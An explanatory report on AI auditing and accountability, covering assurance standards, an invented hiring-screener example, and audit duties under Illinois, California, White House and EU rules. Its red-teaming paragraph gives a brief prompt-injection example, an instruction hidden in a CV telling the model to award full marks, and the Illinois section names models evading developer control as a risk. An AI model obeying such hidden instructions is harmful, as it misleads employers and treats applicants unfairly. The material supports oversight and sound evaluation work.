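# Auditing AI systems and deciding who is accountable for them

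## What an AI audit is and who takes part in it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion to people who intend to rely on it. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or a promise the company has made. Depending on the criteria, the auditor may test the system's outputs, read its design records or examine how its developers make decisions.

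Auditing comes largely from accountancy. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates its modern history from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders had put their money into large companies run by professional managers and needed a way to hold those managers to account. Buyers of AI systems and the people those systems are used to assess are in a similar position. They seldom see the training data or the developer's internal test results, and many could not interpret them if they did.

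### The cast of an invented example

A hypothetical hiring case shows who the parties are. A large employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it licenses a screening tool from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose language model that another company develops and sells access to. For each application, the tool produces a score and a short summary, which the recruiters use when choosing whom to interview.

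| Party in the invented example | General term | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer | Trains the general-purpose model and sells access to it |
| Screening vendor | Developer | Builds the screener on that model and sells it to employers |
| Employer | Deployer | Puts the screener to work in its own hiring |
| Recruiters | Users | Read the scores and summaries and choose whom to interview |
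| Applicants | Affected persons | Apply for jobs and receive scores they may never see |

Two of the five parties are developers, one of a model and one of an application. European Union law calls both "providers".

### Three parties and five elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, has a general standard for checking things other than past financial results, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It can be used for greenhouse-gas figures, IT systems and compliance with a law, and its terms are general enough to fit an AI system. A framework issued with the standard lists five elements of such a check: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

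The three parties are the responsible party, who answers for what is being audited; the practitioner, or auditor, who gathers evidence and forms a conclusion; and the intended users, who make decisions based on that conclusion. "Intended users" here means readers of the report, as distinct from the recruiters who use the invented screener. The IAASB restricts overlap between these roles. The auditor cannot be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party may commission the audit and may be one of the intended users, but not the only one. If nobody else will read the report, the auditor may still follow the standard's principles, with a statement in the report restricting its use to the responsible party.

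Suppose the invented vendor claims that its screener scores men and women alike within a stated margin, hires an auditor to test the claim, and gives the report to the employer. The vendor is the responsible party and the employer is an intended user. If the employer later commissions an audit of its own hiring process to satisfy a regulator, the employer becomes the responsible party. The applicants have a great deal at stake in both audits but may have no role in either. When a report could have many readers with different interests, the IAASB lets the parties limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests.

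In the vendor's case, the auditor tests a claim that someone else has made, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor takes the measurements and reports them, so no prior claim is needed, but the auditor must still establish that the measurements are sound. The IAASB gives the example of a greenhouse-gas statement. Someone who only compiles the figures would not test the monitoring devices, but an auditor in a direct engagement would calibrate them or test their calibration. An auditor who computes the screener's scores by sex from the vendor's logs must similarly check whether the logs are complete.

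The subject matter of an audit has to be identifiable and consistently measurable. "The screener" is too vague if the vendor maintains several versions and each customer configures its own.

According to the IAASB, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must have access to them. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. A vague expectation such as "the screener treats applicants fairly" does not qualify until somebody states how to measure fairness and how large a gap counts as a failure. Even when criteria are precise, the choice between them partly determines the result before testing starts. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator may measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat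 purchases within three months, and they may reach different conclusions about the same company.

Auditors need enough evidence of appropriate quality. They obtain it by inspecting records, watching procedures, questioning staff, and repeating calculations or whole procedures themselves. The IAASB expects this evidence to be usually "persuasive rather than conclusive". An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. In the written report, the auditor states the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises the work, and separates the conclusion from any recommendations so that readers do not confuse the two.

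### Limited and reasonable assurance

An audit can provide reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with a named law. A departure from the law is material if it is large enough to affect what readers of the report decide. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion and words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" that suggests material non-compliance.

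The wording differs because the work differs, most clearly in how the auditor treats controls. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure. Suppose the invented vendor has a rule that a senior engineer must approve every update to the screener before customers receive it. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the written policy and interview the head of engineering. For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to go beyond interviews to establish that the control exists and is sensibly designed. If the conclusion depends on the control, the auditor also has to test whether it works in practice, for instance by checking a sample of past updates for the approvals.

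A limited-assurance report must state that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have. The IAASB allows anything from just above a level that raises readers' confidence more than trivially to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same wording may rest on very different amounts of work. Readers can judge how much work was done only from the summary of procedures. An auditor who can't find enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance conclusion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, and criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance.

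Neither level is a guarantee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It uses a term from older industries, the "expectations gap", for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors do. It also proposes a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, on which reasonable assurance corresponds to the second step.

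### How auditing reached AI

The best-known early audits of AI systems drew little on this apparatus. They were modeled on the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists have used since the 1950s to detect discrimination. In a 2004 study that Mökander describes, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying the names on otherwise similar applications. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. The employers had not asked for the test, and they had made no claim that it was meant to check.

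A 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, helped start a literature on auditing software, and several prominent outside studies of bias followed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats this investigation as a leading case of an AI audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that systems that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

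Such studies drew public attention, and the companies concerned had no hand in the conclusions. But *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that outside auditors usually examine a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people, and that they can query the finished product but cannot see its training data or earlier versions of the model. The paper, most of whose authors then worked at Google, proposed an internal audit instead. A dedicated team of employees follows a product through development and judges it against the organisation's declared ethical principles. Each stage produces documents that together make up the audit report, and the findings can lead the company to abandon the product before launch. Much of the method came from older industries. For example, aerospace engineers list in advance the ways a design could fail,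 and makers of medical devices keep a file that documents every stage of design.

Internal auditors have more access than external ones, but their audits are less credible. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results externally. Raji and colleagues expected their internal audit to produce documents that external auditors could use, and did not offer it as a substitute for outside scrutiny.

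*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), brought accountancy's model into AI policy by applying the profession's five elements to AI. The CDEI began by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it or avoid one that does. To prevent both mistakes, somebody has to collect reliable evidence about the system and convey it to people who lack the expertise to judge it themselves. The CDEI wanted a market of independent firms to do this work, supported by standards and a trained profession.

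### Audit, assurance and neighbouring terms

Authors disagree about what "audit" and "assurance" mean. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for a somewhat punitive check of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They take this distinction from business accounting and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this work. The IAASB does not make the same distinction, since an assurance engagement can examine either a process or a result.

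The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, and includes audits among the techniques for doing so. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines an effective external audit more narrowly, requiring formal access to the system and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. ProPublica's study would not meet those requirements. Accountants restrict the term "audit" in a different way. The title of ISAE 3000 excludes "audits or reviews of historical financial information", so an accountant who checked the invented screener under that standard would call the work an assurance engagement rather than an audit.

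Here, "audit" has the broad meaning given at the outset. It covers checks of both outputs and procedures, before or after release, including internal audits and outside studies that state their criteria. "Assurance" means both the justified confidence that a check gives the people who rely on it and the work of producing that confidence.

Several other activities supply material for an audit or follow from it. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Measuring how often the invented screener gives the same application two different scores is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the figure with a criterion and reports a conclusion. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, for example by hiding an instruction in a CV that tells the model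 to award full marks. It can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, since another team, or the same team with more time, might find one.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process, system or person meets specified requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) takes this definition from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment. A certificate is commonly based on an audit, but an audit can also end in an adverse conclusion and no certificate. Consulting falls outside all of these terms, because a consultant works for the client's benefit and need not reach a conclusion that others can use. The UK government guidance also treats work done without standards as advice rather than assurance.

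The remaining distinction is who does the checking. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier, or sends someone to do it. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the auditee nor its customers. By this definition, an auditor that the invented vendor hires and pays is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would put the same auditor in the second group, because it reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. This stricter definition reflects a judgement that a paid contractor is not fully independent. Kim and colleagues ask only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "third-party audit" alone who paid for the audit.

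### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often commission audits in the name of accountability, a term that overlaps with responsibility and liability. Responsibility is having a task to do, or a part in what happened. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. In the invented example, a recruiter is responsible for reading an application before rejecting it, the head of recruitment is accountable to the employer's board for how the team uses the scores, and the employer may be liable to an applicant it unlawfully rejected. Raji and colleagues combine the first two meanings when they define accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system. They add that an algorithm cannot be accountable because it is neither a moral nor a legal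 agent, so the duty falls on the organisations that design and deploy it.

An audit can establish whether people carried out their tasks, such as whether the vendor's engineer approved each update. The auditor does not take over those tasks, and is accountable for the audit's conclusion but not for the screener.

An audit supplies evidence to a board, a customer or a regulator, but it leads to accountability only if someone with power over the auditee acts on that evidence. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits rarely lead to real accountability. They cite work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that attributes this partly to auditors focusing on model outputs and neglecting the organisations behind the models.

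Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help courts assign liability accurately after an incident, and they note that a favourable report could help clear a company by showing that it followed recognised good practice. The report is still only evidence. A note in ISO/IEC 17000, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, says that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. If a rejected applicant sued the invented employer, the court could learn something about the software from a clean report on the vendor's screener, but very little about what the recruiters did with its scores.

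## When an audit is required by law or promise

Most companies can legally build or use an AI system without hiring an outside auditor. The exceptions depend on what a company builds, how large it is and where it operates. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law under which the largest frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. In September six companies voluntarily promised the White House to bring in outside auditors. A California bill introduced in December would place evaluators inside the companies. The European Union requires annual audits of very large online platforms, but its AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

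| Source of the duty | Whom it covers | Who does the checking | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent third party, every year | From 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Six companies that signed it | External auditor or evaluator | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 |
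| California AB 1 (a bill, not yet law) | Major frontier developers | Evaluators placed inside the company | No date yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Independent auditor, every year | First reports published in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI systems | The developer itself or, in some cases, an approved outside body | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

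### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

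A company needs an audit if it is what the Act calls a "large frontier developer", meaning that it meets two tests. First, it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Second, it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit covers the company's compliance, so a developer with several models needs only one audit a year.

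The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of section 10 of the Act. The main one is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Act covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. An audit under section 10 would not establish whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

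The developer must explain in its framework how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it assesses its models for them and what safeguards it applies. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must then comply with the framework, so it writes many of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards only if it can guide a complete novice through making a biological weapon. If the model falls short of that threshold, the auditor could find that the developer followed its framework, even if most outside experts would have set the threshold lower. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the Act does not require it to follow any particular one.

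Section 10 also covers the reports that developers publish with new models, the summaries they regularly send the state about risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's text limits the audit to section 10, although the law firm Cooley describes it as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

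The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not name those standards or specify whether the assurance must be limited or reasonable.

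The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking. These rules protect trade secrets, but they could make it harder for the auditor to keep the evidence behind a conclusion.

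In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements where there were any. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given those people enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and explains the methods.

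Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Section 10 does not entitle either office to the full report, so they may see no more of it than the public does.

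The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include failing to have the audit and failing to comply with one's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Publicity and the audit's findings may matter more to developers than the fines. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice.

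The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large frontier developers must begin filing disclosure statements with the state. The framework and audit duties start a year later. A company that first meets both tests after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act specifies when a developer must hire an auditor but not when the auditor must finish, so the first public reports could appear well after January 2028.

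### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Capitol News Illinois reports that Illinois's SB 315 mirrors California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both signed in late 2025. According to Cooley, all three states require frontier developers to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general enforces the law in each. California and New York do not require an independent audit. In those two states, outsiders have only the developer's word that it followed its framework unless an employee speaks up, an incident exposes a problem or the attorney general investigates.

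California adopted standards for independent AI audits in September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but SB 53 still does not require a frontier developer to commission an independent audit.

A developer could eventually satisfy the Illinois law by complying with federal requirements. The state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, but only one that requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. A voluntary promise to the federal government would not obviously qualify.

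### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which later announcements list under SpaceX) made such a promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

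1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
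4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes problems.

This arrangement resembles financial oversight at large companies, where managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, and external auditors report to a board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

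The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

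On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would use to judge its controls. An auditor hired early could point out that a draft standard is too vague to test, but one who helps write the standard would later be checking work that is partly their own.

The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms, but the gaps are real. The Illinois Act, by contrast,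 bars financial interests between the auditor and the company it audits, as well as fees that depend on the result.

As Mascellino describes them, the four commitments send the auditor's findings to the company's own board and do not require publication. A report that only the board reads may improve the company's controls, but it gives customers and the public no more reason for confidence.

Earlier promises had the same weakness. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that independent experts would do part of their security testing. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord adds a board committee and, since December, deadlines.

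### California's proposal for auditors inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

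In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a formal co-sponsor.

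The main argument for embedding evaluators is timing. A developer may train and release several models between two annual audits, and it may use a model internally for months before releasing it. An annual auditor mostly reconstructs past decisions from documents, whereas an evaluator inside the company could see a test result before managers decide what to do about it. The drawback is that embedded evaluators may become less independent. Someone who works with a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions and hesitate to criticize a decision after watching them make it.

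AB 1 is still only a bill, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws for three years after enactment if they specifically regulate AI model development. Depending on the final wording, such a law could block parts of AB 1 and might also affect the audit duty in Illinois.

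### What platform audits in Europe have shown

Large online platforms have gone through legally required annual audits, but frontier AI developers have not yet. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The law is not specific to AI, but the auditors check whether platforms meet duties that concern algorithms, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the systems that recommend content. These are the largest set of mandatory audits that deal with algorithms.

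The auditor gives an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or why it will not. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on some point must explain why.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors found that platforms complied with many duties and fell short on others. They gave no conclusion on some duties, partly because the European Commission was already investigating the same conduct. Auditors have good reason to be cautious while a regulator is gathering its own evidence, but readers got no independent view on some of the most disputed questions.

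Some duties are also easier to audit than others. An auditor can easily check whether a platform gives users a way to report illegal content. But Article 35 requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and there is no accepted way to measure whether, for example, a change to a recommendation algorithm meets that standard for risks to elections. If the auditor uses benchmarks that the platform chose, a positive conclusion shows mainly that the platform met its own interpretation of the law. Auditors in Illinois are likely to face the same problem when they judge developers against the developers' own frameworks.

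### The EU AI Act and self-assessment

Before an AI system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk goes on the market, its developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The two main groups of high-risk systems are AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

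Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the developer does it alone. The developer checks its quality management system against the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to review them before the system is sold.

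Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU member state has approved to carry out assessments. The developer of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can avoid this only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises for this purpose. If those standards do not exist yet, or the developer has followed only part of them, the notified body must examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation. For AI in products such as medical devices, the developer follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. In every case, the system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the earlier checks no longer cover it.

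In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Cooley cites conformity assessment and the DSA as part of an international trend toward verification. It also cites Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes. The comparison with Illinois is loose where the EU developer assesses itself, because self-assessment does not provide an independent conclusion. It does require the developer to examine its system in a structured way and keep records that an authority can inspect.

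### What the invented employer can require

In the invented hiring example, the screener counts as high-risk in the EU because it evaluates job applicants. If the vendor sells the screener there after 2 December 2027, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which it may do itself. The company that built the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties under the AI Act, which do not include a conformity assessment. In Illinois, that company may need an annual audit if it is large enough, but the auditor would examine catastrophic risks, not hiring.

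In some places, the employer may have to arrange its own audit. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools before employers use them. Elsewhere, the employer's best opportunity to secure an audit is before it signs the contract with the vendor, because the vendor has much less reason to agree afterward. The employer can make an independent audit a condition of purchase and specify who may carry it out, what access the auditor will have and when the report is due.

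## Choosing the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

An employer that makes an independent audit a condition of purchase still has to settle the audit's scope (the part of the system or organisation that the auditor examines), criteria and level of assurance. If the parties choose these badly, even a faultless audit may not answer the question the employer cares about.

### Organisation, model and application

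A general-purpose model may pass through several companies before it affects anyone, and each company sees only part of what happens. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines how the company that develops the model makes decisions, manages quality and assigns responsibility. A model audit tests the model after its initial training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, before release and while people are using it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme from language models to systems that also produce images, audio and code.

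Suppose that, in the invented hiring example, an auditor examines only the model developer's governance, by reviewing its procedures, assembling a dated record of how it built the model and mapping who is responsible for what. This might reveal that nobody checked the training data for personal information, a lapse that companies further down the chain could hardly discover for themselves. But the vendor wrote the instructions that turn the model into a screener. If those instructions reward unbroken employment, and so mark down applicants who took time off to care for children, the developer's files will not show it.

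A model audit examines the system's behaviour more directly. *Auditing large language models* suggests testing at least four characteristics: performance on a wide range of tasks, robustness to unexpected input, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. This is difficult because the auditor has to test without a particular use in mind. One truthfulness test that the paper discusses has 817 questions from 38 domains, but a model that does well on it may still make things up in a specialised task such as summarising CVs. Discrimination is even harder to judge in a model audit. The auditor can look for biases in the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country, so the paper leaves that judgement mainly to application audits.

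An application auditor first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model developer intended. The auditor then measures how the outputs affect people, regardless of that purpose, for instance by comparing the screener's scores for applicants with and without career breaks. This comparison would reveal the invented vendor's mistake. The auditor can usually make it without direct access to the underlying model, but may then be unable to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the vendor's instructions.

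Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits give effective assurance only if auditors coordinate them. If a model auditor finds that the model reads Polish CVs poorly, the application auditor should check whether the vendor has allowed for that. The vendor should send its records of errors to the model developer, and the governance auditor should check that the developer has a procedure for using them.

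The scheme leaves out full governance audits of companies that build applications, because there are so many of these companies that the audits would be hard to carry out. An application auditor would check that the invented vendor had tested the screener and planned to monitor it, but might never check whether a senior engineer really approved each update. The employer's own hiring process gets even less attention. *Auditing large language models* also proposes making governance and model audits compulsory and using application audits more selectively. That priority makes sense for risks that begin with the model, but a rejected applicant has most to gain from an audit of the application.

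### Faults between the parts

Some failures come from the way parts work together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. Aviation has long had dedicated audits of how components fit together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for equivalent audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how parts of an AI system interact with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems.

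Of these 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Only 26 (44.8%) used the word "auditor", usually without stating the auditor's position or qualifications. The documents contained more than 28 different approaches and set out to assess 33 different qualities, an average of seven per document. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69% of documents. Three qualities specific to integration were rare. Compatibility between parts appeared in six documents, completeness in five and oversight in four. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

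Davis and colleagues also found audits with titles broader than their evidence. One was presented as an audit of systems that classify melanoma but measured only the models. Few audits followed a general-purpose model through to a finished product, because model developers and the companies that build on their models rarely collaborated on audits.

The review probably understates what practitioners do. Its searches date from November 2024, it relied mostly on academic databases, and it left out standards from ISO and the engineers' association IEEE. Academics also have more reason to publish a new method than to report the routine use of an old one. Even so, an employer can't assume that two vendors' screeners have had similar audits just because both have had an "AI audit".

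### Policy, law or standard

The auditor of the invented screener could judge it against the vendor's own policy, a law or a published standard. The policy may be the easiest to test. If the vendor promises that average scores for men and women will differ by no more than two points out of 100, the auditor can calculate the difference. But the vendor chose both the measure and the margin, and may loosen them later.

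A law has more authority, because the company did not write it and a court can enforce it. But laws often set no numerical threshold. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify what that means for a hiring tool. Employment law also differs between countries, so a finding that the screener complies in one country may be of little use in another.

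A standard is a text that experts from companies, governments and universities agree on through a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. It is usually more detailed than a law, and buyers can compare companies more easily when many of them follow the same one. But standards take years to write, and the best-known one for AI covers how a company is run, with little on how well its products work.

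Auditors can also look for problems that no rule anticipated. *Auditing large language models* distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system or company with existing rules, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what might go wrong. It argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to be enough for language models, because one model has too many uses for any single sector's rules to cover. A risk audit of the invented screener might reveal that applicants can raise their scores by pasting the job advertisement into their CVs.

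Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to combine these criteria. The auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would be free to choose their own measurements, so that a company could not pass by selecting tests it was sure to do well on.

In the EU, technical standards are supposed to make the AI Act's general requirements testable. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard also meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was a quality-management standard called prEN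 18286. At that time, the two bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026, when the set was still incomplete. Until the relevant standards are listed, an auditor who checks a screener against the Act has to decide and explain what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

### What the main certificates cover

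ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its work with AI. A certificate means that a certifier found such a system in the part of the organisation it covers. It does not show that any product is safe, accurate or fair. The invented vendor could earn a certificate for its well-run procedure for finding and correcting bias even if its current screener still scored women too low. The certificate also does not give the vendor the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a listed European standard.

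ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must have auditors who understand both AI and management systems, and the general rules forbid certifiers to work as consultants on management systems. These requirements should make certificates from different bodies more comparable, but the certificates still cover only the management system.

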